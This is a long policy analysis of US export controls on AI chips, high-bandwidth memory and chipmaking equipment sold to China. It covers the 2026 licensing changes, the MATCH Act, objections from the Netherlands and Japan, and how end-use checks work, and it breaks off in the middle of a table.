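The 2022 rule restricted an AI chip only if it exceeded two limits, one on processing power and the other on the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips, set at 600 gigabytes (GB) per second. Nvidia's H100 exceeded both. For China, Nvidia made the H800, which kept nearly all of the H100's processing power for AI but reduced the data speed from 900 GB per second to 400. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, so the slower connections evidently did not prevent advanced work.

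BIS dropped the connection-speed test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November. The main measure is now total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. The main limit is 4,800, and a second test, based on performance relative to the chip's area, covers some less powerful chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, which also met the new limits.

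The November 2023 changes also introduced a headquarters test. Supplying restricted chips to a company anywhere in the world requires a licence if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese cloud company therefore cannot avoid the rule by ordering through its Malaysian subsidiary. In May 2026, BIS restated the test in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which suggests that some exporters had overlooked it or doubted that it still applied.

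The headquarters test is simpler to apply than an ownership rule, but it misses front companies with no Chinese parent. A Chinese company might also try to avoid it by moving its headquarters to Singapore. The November 2026 rule partly addresses this by requiring chip exporters, foundries and data centres to check for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control.

Until 2026, officials reviewed applications to sell these chips to Chinese companies with a presumption of denial. When BIS relaxed that presumption for some chips, it expected 100 more applications a year because companies are more likely to apply if officials judge each case on its merits.

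### High-bandwidth memory as a worked case

High-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips, reduces the time an AI processor spends waiting for data. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis has estimated that it accounts for roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. Until December 2024, Chinese companies could buy large amounts of it. Huawei, which could not buy Nvidia's best processors, used imported memory, mostly from Samsung, in its own processors.

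The December 2024 rule measures how much data the memory can transfer for its size:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB per second ÷ area of the package or stack in square millimetres

According to CSIS, if the result is above 3.3, the sale faces a presumption of denial for every buyer in China and for Chinese-headquartered companies elsewhere. Huawei, for example, cannot avoid the rule by buying through a subsidiary in Vietnam.

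A stack with an area of 100 square millimetres that transfers 300 GB per second has a density of 3.0, which is below the threshold. At 400 GB per second, its density is 4.0, which is too high. Splitting the faster stack in half would not help the manufacturer, because each half would transfer 200 GB per second from 50 square millimetres and still have a density of 4.0. Spreading the 400 GB per second over 125 square millimetres would lower the density to 3.2, but the larger stack would take up scarce space beside the processor.

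In practice the threshold separates HBM2, introduced in 2016, from HBM2e and later generations. Chinese customers can still buy HBM2, but only if the manufacturer sells it directly to the end user, not through a distributor, and the buyer does not use it for AI or put it into AI chips.

The first condition removes the distributor who could pass the memory on. The second still relies on the buyer to tell the truth, so HBM2 has much the same weakness as a dual-purpose tool. Sellers of newer memory do not have to judge the buyer's honesty.

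This control is also easier to enforce than one on AI servers because only SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make significant amounts of high-bandwidth memory. BIS claims jurisdiction over the two South Korean companies' products because they are made with American machines. However, the rule came two years after the first chip controls and did not affect memory that Chinese companies had already bought.

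### Chinese companies that rent chips abroad

A Chinese company can get around a country-wide rule by smuggling chips through third countries. It can also rent time on chips in a data centre in Malaysia and send its work there over the internet, without importing any.

Remote access to chips was largely outside US export controls. In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The headquarters test stopped a Chinese company from buying restricted chips in Malaysia without a licence, but not from renting the same chips from a Malaysian owner.

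On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. Exporters now need a licence if they know that restricted chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, a tiny fraction of what the largest AI data centres hold. It is therefore low enough to cover any serious effort to train a leading model.

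Morrison Foerster explains that data centres count as a single data centre if their operator links them to share work. A Chinese company could still rent fewer than 760 chips at each of several unconnected sites. These chips would be of limited use for training a large model, which requires chips to exchange data constantly, but they could work well for running finished models.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS says that these do not pose the same threat to national security. Although the rule is based on where companies have their headquarters, this exemption depends on how the chips are used. The same chips can also train a general-purpose model, so the exemption makes data centres responsible for knowing what their customers are doing.

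Officials will review applications case by case. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or risk losing access to future exports. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. BIS describes the new control as applying to overseas data centres, so Chinese companies can apparently still rent chips inside the United States.

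BIS may also have trouble interpreting a rule that it did not draft. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and quotes a researcher who had never seen this happen with a BIS rule.

### What the United States now licenses

In January 2026 the United States relaxed its controls on chips sold directly to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. Nvidia's H200, which has the same processing power as the H100 and faster memory, falls within these limits. Chips qualify only if they were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia cannot design a new chip for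 China to fit these limits, as it did under earlier limits with the H800.

The applicant must certify that the exports will not delay American orders. Shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export. The applicant must also list remote users from China and several other countries, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers. Officials again have to judge who will use the chips in order to grant these exceptions.

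The presumption of denial still applies to Chinese companies' operations outside China and to chips re-exported from third countries. On paper, a Chinese company can therefore get H200s more easily for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Singapore.

BIS approved the export of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to figures from the House Foreign Affairs Committee in Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Companies had asked to export 3.4 million. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military links, and BIS had cited links of this kind to justify restricting the whole country.

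The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler pressed staff to approve these sales faster. If all the approved chips were in the H200's class, they would exceed Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

Far fewer chips have reached China than the United States has approved. The committee's records are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' report on the approvals (2026). In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China also has its own import licences for the chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*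 (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August.

Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter, roughly 100,000 at $25,000 each, before it stopped shipping them. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company has left Chinese data centre sales out of its next forecast. Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security was changing the company's market in major ways, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). In late 2026, Beijing and Nvidia limited lawful trade in H200s more than American licensing officials did.

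### Could Japan and the Netherlands do the same?

Japan and the Netherlands already require a licence to send listed machines to China. Either government could leave its list unchanged and start refusing every Chinese application. The Dutch government has come close to doing this for extreme ultraviolet equipment, without a law that names China. In July 2019 the United States persuaded it to cancel a licence to send such equipment to SMIC, according to Reuters reporting cited by CSIS, and Chinese companies still cannot buy these machines.

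A country-neutral list has an advantage over the American approach. A listed Japanese etcher also needs a licence to go to Malaysia, so officials can ask about the buyer's Chinese connections before the machine leaves Japan. Until November 2026, American officials received no licence applications for most AI chips going to Malaysia.

A blanket refusal would be harder to defend for machines with many civilian uses. Dutch officials are supposed to weigh cases individually, and an exporter barred from selling to a harmless factory might argue in court that they had not. In Japan, the ministry would presumably have to connect its refusals to international peace and security, which is easier for a machine that only makes advanced chips than for an ordinary cleaning tool.

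The policy would also not affect products that need no licence. To cover dual-purpose tools and components, the two governments would have to list many more items for every destination, then issue broad licences for trusted countries. Japan would need to do this carefully to avoid disrupting lawful trade, as its 2019 controls on hydrogen fluoride did.

Refusing licences without announcing a policy might reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation, but allies would find it harder to confirm that everyone was doing the same. This could cause problems with Washington, because one exemption from US jurisdiction over foreign-made machines requires the exporting country to apply "the same license review policy".

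### How much the toolmakers stand to lose

The five leading toolmakers earned about $38 billion in China in 2024, and a ban on all sales there would put that annual revenue at risk. The existing rules cover far less, and up to 2024 sales had not obviously fallen under them. CSIS found that the three largest American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figure is an estimate. ASML and the two leading Japanese companies also did better in China than in the rest of the world. But stockpiling inflated these figures, so part of the loss from the controls may only have been delayed.

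CSIS also argues that controls shift demand to other countries rather than eliminate it. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, told analysts in July 2024 that the company forecasts worldwide demand for wafers, regardless of which country makes them. If SMIC cannot buy a machine for advanced chips, a factory in Taiwan may buy one to serve the same customers. The argument is less convincing for older chips, because companies outside China are reluctant to build factories for them while they fear Chinese overcapacity. Under a ban on all machines, toolmakers would therefore lose many sales that buyers elsewhere would not replace.

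American companies lose more business when their government acts alone. Many commenters told BIS that foreign customers would "design out" American products, replacing them with parts outside US jurisdiction. BIS has tried to limit this damage by reviewing applications under its end-use rule case by case when a foreign product that needs no US licence does the same job. This protects American sales, but it also means gaps in allied controls can lead BIS to approve exports.

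### Did the controls speed up China's own toolmakers?

Critics argue that restrictions give China a reason to replace foreign machines and deprive foreign companies of revenue they could spend on research. CSIS replies that China was trying to replace foreign machines long before the main controls. A government roadmap from September 2015 called for Chinese companies to supply half of the equipment for 90–32 nm production by 2020 and 30 percent for 20–14 nm by 2025. It also set targets for domestic immersion lithography by 2025 and extreme ultraviolet lithography by 2030. The Chinese toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, a year before the October 2022 rule.

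China also came to dominate solar cells and the machines that make them, although the United States put no export controls on that equipment. Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers was already growing very quickly before 2022, then grew somewhat more slowly. CSIS thinks the slowdown may have happened because the controls cut off foreign help, but accepts that the data are inconclusive.

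Some of its other evidence supports the critics. After the United States cut off chip sales to the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE in April 2018, China's leaders and companies became more determined to do without American suppliers. In 2019, before any significant US controls applied to YMTC, the company and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full time to remove American technology from its production because they feared such controls.

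The newest figures also strengthen the critics' case. If the CSIS estimate for 2023 and the MIR estimate for 2025 are roughly comparable, Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market doubled in the two years after the controls tightened. Subsidies and better products may explain much of the increase, but the controls probably sped up a shift that China had already begun, mainly in etching and deposition, where its companies were closest to replacing foreign machines.

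Lifting the controls would not necessarily reverse the shift. CSIS compares the critics' argument to proposing to sell China nuclear submarines to pay for better American ones. China would buy them, copy them and keep supporting its own shipyards. The comparison is extreme, since an etcher has many harmless uses, but it is probably right about how China would respond. When the United States allowed H200 sales in 2026, China limited its imports, and James reports that domestic chips were taking over the market.

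CSIS concludes that partial controls have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and few of the benefits. This conclusion partly applies to the Japanese and Dutch lists of 2023.

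## Extending controls to goods made in other countries

The United States can fill some of the gaps in the Japanese and Dutch lists without waiting for either government to act. Two rules can require a foreign company to get a US licence before it ships a foreign-made machine to China. The de minimis rule depends on how much American content the machine contains, and the foreign direct product rule depends on whether American technology was used to make it.

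### Counting American content

"De minimis" is a legal term for an amount too small to matter. To apply the rule, an exporter compares the American content of a foreign product with the product's price:

American share = value of controlled American content ÷ price of the finished product

A foreign-made product going to China falls under US jurisdiction if controlled American content makes up more than 25 percent of its price. Controlled content means parts and software that would themselves need a licence to go to China. Suppose a Japanese etcher sells for $8 million and contains $1.6 million of controlled American parts and $2 million of American parts that need no licence. The controlled share is 1.6 ÷ 8, or 20 percent, so the rule does not cover the etcher, although American parts make up 45 percent of its price.

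A toolmaker whose product is just above the threshold can bring it below by replacing a few American parts. BIS has therefore reduced the threshold to zero for some products. In October 2023 it did so for certain ASML immersion machines, including the NXT:1980i, if they were going to advanced-node plants in China.

### From Huawei's chips to whole machines

A chip from a Taiwanese factory may contain no American parts, but American machines helped to make it. The United States uses this dependence to claim jurisdiction over such goods through the foreign direct product rule (FDPR). An exporter needs a US licence if the product is made with the American technology, software or equipment that the rule specifies and is going to a destination or buyer that the rule covers, unless an exemption applies.

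In May 2020 BIS applied the rule to chips that Huawei had designed. Huawei could still buy standard chips designed by other companies, so in August BIS extended the rule to any chip made with the specified American technology if Huawei was a party to the sale. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. The rule worked largely because no leading chip factory could operate without American equipment. In October 2022 BIS added versions of the rule for advanced AI chips and supercomputers.

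The December 2024 versions apply to chipmaking equipment. One covers certain advanced machines going to any buyer in China. The other covers a wider range of tools, including many dual-purpose ones, if they are going to particular companies on the Entity List, including SMIC.

Both versions can apply because of a single component. Suppose a Taiwanese factory uses an American deposition tool to make a simple controller chip. A Japanese company buys the chip for a few dollars and puts it in an etcher worth millions. The etcher contains a product of American equipment, which meets the rule's first condition. Almost every modern machine contains chips, and almost every chip factory uses American tools. BIS told exporters to treat the presence of any chip as a red flag that the rule might apply.

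### One tool from three countries

Suppose a Japanese toolmaker can ship an advanced etcher from its plant in Yokohama or its plant in Malaysia, and a competitor makes the same tool in South Korea. The etcher is on Japan's list and is covered by the December 2024 rule. All three factories also make an ordinary etcher, which Japan does not list.

| Shipped from | Advanced etcher, to any Chinese-owned factory | Ordinary etcher, to an SMIC plant covered by the rule |
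|---|---|---|
| Japan | Japanese licence, reviewed case by case; no US licence | No licence, unless there is a weapons connection |
| Japanese firm's plant in Malaysia | US licence, with a presumption of denial | US licence |
| South Korea | US licence, with a presumption of denial | US licence |

The difference arises because BIS exempts equipment shipped from 33 countries, including Japan but not Malaysia or South Korea. The exemption depends on where the machine is shipped from, so it does not cover machines that the Japanese company ships from Malaysia.

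This reverses the incentive to relocate from Japan to Malaysia. A company that moved would now trade a Japanese review it might pass for an American one it would probably fail. It could still move to another exempt country, but most of those that could host such a plant have their own controls.

### What earns an exemption

The 33 countries include the Netherlands, Germany and most other EU members. When BIS drew up the list, it left out Singapore, Taiwan and Israel, although all three have chip or equipment industries.

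BIS tied the exemption to "equivalent" controls, and its treatment of the NXT:1980i shows how such a test can work. The United States claimed jurisdiction over the machine through the zero threshold of 2023, which did not apply if the exporting country had the machine on its own control list. The Dutch government listed it in September 2024, and ASML began applying to The Hague for export licences instead of Washington.

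Comparing how two governments treat buyers is much harder than checking whether they list the same machine, particularly when one of them does not publish its licensing decisions. Japan received its exemption without adopting a presumption of denial or naming any Chinese chipmaker. Taiwan, which already had China-specific equipment controls, did not receive one. The exempt group also includes Iceland and Latvia, which are not significant makers of chip equipment, so BIS is very unlikely to have compared every country's chip controls in detail.

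The exemption leaves the gap in end-user controls open, because SMIC can still buy an unlisted tool from Yokohama without a licence from either government. Japan already has the full benefit of the exemption, so adding an end-user list would not increase that benefit.

### How the MATCH Act would work

The MATCH Act would make allies' treatment of particular factories part of the test. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the first version in April 2026 with sponsors from both parties. Under this bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), the process would run as follows:

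1. Within 60 days, US officials list the machines and factories that the act covers. Diplomats meanwhile ask allies to restrict them.
2. On day 150 at the latest, officials either certify that every allied supplier country has adopted the required controls or give Congress a list of those that have not.
3. The United States then claims jurisdiction over covered equipment from the countries on that list and applies its own controls.
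4. If an ally later adopts the controls, officials may lift the American ones. If the ally weakens its rules again, they must reimpose them within 60 days of determining that it has done so.

To pass, an ally would have to stop sales of covered machines to all of China, except to existing factories that foreign companies own and run. It would also have to refuse licences for a much wider range of goods, and for servicing, at covered factories.

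The bill covers machines that China does not make in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. It names some, including every immersion lithography machine "regardless of overlay". An NXT:1980i, whose overlay falls just outside the strictest US threshold, could no longer go to any Chinese-owned plant, even one making only 28 nm chips.

Covered factories include advanced-node plants and any facility of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei or Hua Hong, a Chinese foundry known mainly for older chips. They also include any plant that one of these companies has ever owned or that is "manufacturing at the direction of" one of them. That wording could cover a factory that works for Huawei under another name, though officials would still have to discover the arrangement. Chinese toolmakers' facilities are covered too, so allies would have to restrict components that their own rules mostly do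 not.

The servicing ban would cover repair, calibration, training, software updates and remote troubleshooting. It would therefore reach machines that Chinese factories already own.

The bill would also write the broadest form of the existing American rules into law. That form covers a foreign product if it contains any controlled American content or a chip presumably made with American technology. Few chipmaking machines would fall outside these rules.

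### Differences between the versions

Eleven days later, Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). Baumgartner then offered a milder text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). In June he proposed adding similar text to the annual defence bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

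| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | Baumgartner's later texts, April and June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Policy on sales of covered machines | Denial | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at covered factories | Denial | Denial | Licence required |
| Huawei and Hua Hong named | Yes | Yes | No |
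| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

The Senate bill puts more weight on diplomacy. It describes an agreement, reached partly through "positive incentives", as the best and most sustainable route. Before restricting an ally's equipment, officials would have to certify that they had exhausted diplomatic channels with that country and that further delay would materially undermine US national security. If an ally were still negotiating seriously on day 150, officials could not truthfully certify either that it had complied or that talks had failed. The bill allows one extension but does not specify what happens if the talks outlast it. An administration could use that uncertainty to avoid a confrontation.

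The Senate bill sets a stricter test for taking a type of machine off the list. Chinese companies would have to make enough of the machines to meet 75 percent of demand from China and the other restricted countries. The Chinese machines would also have to be good enough that advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be as willing to use them as the market leader's. Few types of machine are likely to pass soon, because Chinese toolmakers still have only a modest share of their home market.

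Baumgartner's later texts drop the wording about plants that a listed company once owned or now directs. They cover SMIC, CXMT and YMTC only if US end-user or end-use rules already restricted those companies on 1 January 2026. They would still cover Huawei's own chip plants if officials found that the plants made advanced-node chips. For lithography, the texts refer to an entry on the US goods list but remove one of its technical parameters, apparently so that the entry covers immersion machines regardless of their overlay.

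These texts also suggest other ways of applying US law abroad. Officials could remove the existing exemptions for allied countries or rely on General Prohibition 10, a US rule against servicing or otherwise dealing with an item under US jurisdiction when one knows it is involved in a violation. A Dutch engineer might then break US law by repairing a machine covered by the rule, knowing that it had reached a Chinese plant illegally. BIS would write to the heads of allied toolmakers to explain their obligations and the penalties.

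The June text requires American officials to consult allies when they choose the machines and factories, and lets them report to Congress in confidence. Confidential reporting could help a government that is willing to tighten its controls but does not want China to see the terms. Both later texts also state that the act does not direct officials to impose American controls that allies fail to match in practice. This provision protects American toolmakers from losing business to foreign rivals, but it could also give officials a reason not to impose controls if they could not make allied companies comply.

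### The annual defence bill

The act's chances improved when its supporters attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House passed its version of the bill by only 216 votes to 212 in July, but Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, says the war in Iran caused most of the opposition.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips. The Megaspeed affair had given all three measures momentum, although it concerned AI servers, not chipmaking machines. Some doubt remained on the morning of 8 December, when IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat,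 thought the proposal was too broad and might slip to the next year.

Later that day, a senior House Republican released the negotiated text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which included the MATCH Act. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the negotiators had softened the original but that the new version would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). On 9 December the bill was not yet law, though the House could vote on it that week.

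### The argument for acting without allies' consent

Baumgartner's stated aim is to stop the world's most advanced chipmaking equipment from being sold to China. All versions of the act also refer to a "level global playing field". Sales figures support the implied complaint that the field is uneven, because American toolmakers' sales to restricted Chinese companies fell after 2022 while ASML's and Tokyo Electron's grew.

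Supporters can also point to the Dutch government's decision to require export licences for the NXT:1980i after the United States had claimed jurisdiction over it. However, that decision restricted one company's products and left Dutch officials free to approve sales, while the MATCH Act would require them to refuse whole categories of applications.

### The Dutch and European objections

The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the act "extremely ill-advised" and said existing rules and agreements made it unnecessary. He also argued that Europe must be able to decide its own economic future, as ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026) reported. The claim that the act is unnecessary is the weaker argument, because Dutch rules had not stopped ASML's sales to restricted Chinese companies from growing, and the argument about who should decide does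 not depend on how well those rules work.

The loss of control would continue even after the Netherlands had complied. Baumgartner's later texts would require American officials to reimpose US controls if an ally weakened its own, including through its "licensing administration policies or practices". The US government would in effect be supervising how Dutch officials handled applications.

Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in November, "We will not simply be told what to do". He said that if Congress passed the act, the Netherlands would ask the US administration not to enforce it, according to Stan (2026), in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*. The administration might agree, since it has already suspended the Affiliates Rule and reportedly held back approved listings. Stan also notes that the Netherlands criticised American restrictions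 in 2023 but then introduced its own.

Sjoerdsma's first priority was to get the act removed from the defence bill, and he travelled to Washington on 9 December to argue against it. Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026) reported that ten Dutch lawmakers wanted their government to press the European Commission to publicly reject the act's extraterritorial provisions. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, has said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation and not impose them on one another.

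The EU could go further and try to extend its blocking statute to the MATCH Act. The statute forbids European companies from obeying certain foreign sanctions, so extending it would force ASML to break either European or American law. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in California for ASML's machines, so losing access to American parts would seriously harm the company.

Even a Dutch government that wanted to comply would struggle to do so within 150 days, because it has no ordinary power to restrict a named chipmaker. The bills accept other measures with "the same practical effect", so a long list of goods combined with systematic licence refusals might qualify. After the reported deal of January 2023, Japan took about six months to bring its new list into force and the Netherlands took about seven. Both took longer than 150 days, even though their governments had already agreed.

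### Japan and the toolmakers

Japan is in much the same legal position as the Netherlands, except that it could probably name Chinese chipmakers under its existing law. It also has more companies to consider, including Tokyo Electron, Nikon, Canon and Screen. The Japanese government reportedly resisted the American listing of CXMT in 2024, which suggests it would not welcome a law that treats all of CXMT's plants as covered factories.

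The best estimates of the cost are for ASML. The research firm Morningstar estimated that the act could threaten €5–7 billion of the company's sales in China, or 15–21 percent of its total sales in 2025. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put the figure at up to $9 billion. Morningstar added that ASML could redirect most of those sales to other customers because its machines are in such short supply. This is plausible for new machines during an AI boom, but ASML cannot redirect the income from servicing machines already in Chinese factories.

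The act would help American toolmakers by placing the same restrictions on their foreign competitors. But it would also add to the equipment that American companies cannot sell in China, so those with large Chinese sales of ordinary tools could lose more than they gained. A broad claim of jurisdiction also gives foreign customers a reason to avoid American components. Avoiding them would be difficult in the short run because the rule on chips means a toolmaker would have to replace nearly every chip in its machines as well as the American parts.

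### Chinese retaliation

In July, after lawmakers moved to put the three measures into the defence bill, China denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China has made more specific threats to American allies. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had warned Japan of severe economic retaliation if it further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Toyota was worried about losing access to the minerals it needs to make cars.

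In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. China then blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia packages in China, and carmakers in Europe and Japan ran short of these cheap but essential parts. The dispute was over control of a company, not lithography, but it showed how quickly China could hurt European industry.

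China has also copied the American legal method. In October 2025 it announced controls on foreign-made products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value, and on some products made abroad with Chinese rare earth technology. These were in effect Chinese versions of the de minimis and foreign direct product rules, and they singled out uses in advanced chips for closer review. China suspended them that November as part of its truce with the United States, but a government that accepts American jurisdiction over goods made abroad is in a weaker position to dispute China's claim to the same power in principle.

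The threat of retaliation affects how allies might respond to the act. If a Dutch minister refuses ASML's applications, Beijing will hold the minister responsible. If American law blocks the same sales, the minister can say that the Netherlands opposed it. Some allied governments might therefore prefer to object loudly, miss the deadline and let the United States act. China might not accept this excuse, especially if the machines stopped arriving either way.

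### A negotiated agreement

Alternatively, the supplier countries could agree on common rules and enforce them under their own laws. To improve on the 2023 deal, an agreement would need a common list of machines and critical components, the same licensing policy, and a joint approach to particular chipmakers. It would also have to cover servicing, and exports from plants that member countries' companies run outside the group. The rules would need to take effect everywhere on the same day, with little notice, to limit stockpiling.

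Members would need a way to stop each other from approving sales that one of them had refused. COCOM, the Cold War export control group, required every member to agree before any of them could make an exception and sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc. The Wassenaar Arrangement gives its members no such veto. Dutch and Japanese ministers might accept one if it also bound the United States, but American administrations have generally wanted to keep their discretion.

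The core group could be small. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands have the largest toolmakers, Germany makes essential optics, and South Korea has a growing equipment industry and the legal power to join. The United States could offer to add South Korea to the exempt countries and give lasting permission to equip Samsung's and SK Hynix's existing factories in China.

Progress has been slow partly because the governments want different things. The United States wants to hold back China's AI and chip industries, an aim that neither the Japanese nor the Dutch government has declared. The costs are also uneven, because ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales in China now make up a large part of what remains to be restricted. Governments may also disagree about evidence, since a claim that an SMIC plant is using older machines for 7 nm chips, for example, may rest on intelligence that the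 United States does not want to share widely.

American policy has added to the difficulty. In 2026 the United States approved large exports of AI chips to Chinese companies while asking its allies to give up sales of the machines that make such chips. It also suspended its ownership rule in return for Chinese concessions on rare earths. An ally that adopts strict controls at American request has to consider whether Washington will later trade away the matching American rule and leave it to face China alone. The MATCH Act would reduce that risk somewhat by writing the American rules into law, although Baumgartner's versions would expire after five years.

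An agreement would also be easier to enforce. When a machine leaves Yokohama or Rotterdam, Japanese or Dutch customs officers can check it against a licence from their own government. If only American law forbids the sale, those officers have no duty to stop it. The United States must then rely on the exporter to apply for a licence or on investigators to find the shipment afterwards.

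## Checking where goods are after delivery

Customs officers can check a machine against its export licence when it leaves the country, but they cannot see which factory will be using it two years later or what it will be making. Governments enforce a goods list mainly at the border, whereas a buyer can break a rule about users or uses long after delivery. Without some way to check, governments cannot tell which buyers are breaking the rule, and it restrains only those who comply voluntarily.

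### Statements, records and informants

The cheapest tool is an end-user statement, in which the buyer declares what an item is for. For many licensed exports of listed goods worth more than $50,000, the Chinese buyer must obtain the statement from China's commerce ministry, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*. The ministry's involvement makes the document more official, but the Chinese government wants its chipmakers to advance, so it has little reason to look for breaches.

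Licence conditions can limit where a machine goes and what it makes. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Annual Report to Congress* for the 2025 fiscal year, Korean- and Taiwanese-owned fabs in China now need licences for American equipment, and BIS controls their capacity and technology level. Conditions do not apply to goods that need no licence, however. BIS has also sometimes removed conditions without consulting the departments that had agreed to them, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. BIS said those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

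Customs data can point investigators to suspicious trade. American exporters must file an electronic record for nearly every shipment of listed goods to China, but these records don't cover a re-export from Malaysia or a machine shipped from Rotterdam. Ownership records can connect a buyer to a listed company if the records are accurate and investigators can see them. In March 2025 the US Treasury suspended enforcement of a law against anonymous shell companies, as CSIS notes, which makes American front companies harder to trace.

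People in the trade often know more about where goods are than any database records. Service engineers see machines in use, though their employers earn money from the customer. An employee of a trading company was the first to report Toshiba Machine's sales to the Soviet Union. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to reward and protect people who report export violations to BIS, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. Two months later a member of Congress was still questioning the head of BIS about the agency's lack of whistleblower protections (Office of Congresswoman Julie Johnson's *Johnson in Committee* (2026)). Rewards are more likely to attract a broker's employee in Singapore than an engineer in a Chinese fab, who would face a much greater risk.

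### How an American end-use check works

BIS also sends officials to look. It calls these visits end-use checks, and most take place after shipment. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), published in May, describes the process:

1. An analyst in the United States searches shipping and licence records for a risky shipment.
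2. BIS notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and arranges a visit.
3. An export control officer, usually based at an American embassy or consulate, goes to the site, looks for the goods and collects evidence.
4. BIS rates the check favourable, unfavourable (there are signs of misuse or diversion) or unverified (the officer could not complete it).
5. After a bad result, BIS puts the company on an internal watch list. It may also open an investigation or add the company to the public Unverified List.

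The advance notice gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare, as the alleged dummy servers in the Super Micro case illustrate. The way analysts choose which shipments to check is another weakness. They searched millions of records largely by hand, and one looked at the past 12 months of transactions while another went back as far as five years. A senior BIS official compared the work to "finding a needle in a haystack".

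The May audit examined checks aimed at diversion to Russia and Belarus. Of 676 checks in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, BIS rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. Nearly 20 percent therefore found a problem or could not clear the company, and BIS argues that this shows the checks are effective. The figure does not measure how common diversion is, because BIS had picked shipments that already looked risky. A favourable rating applies only to the day of the visit.

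### Visits inside China

A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), covers post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong. The last column of the table shows exports per check.

| Fiscal year | US exports to China and Hong Kong | Checks selected | Exports per check |
|---|---|---|---|
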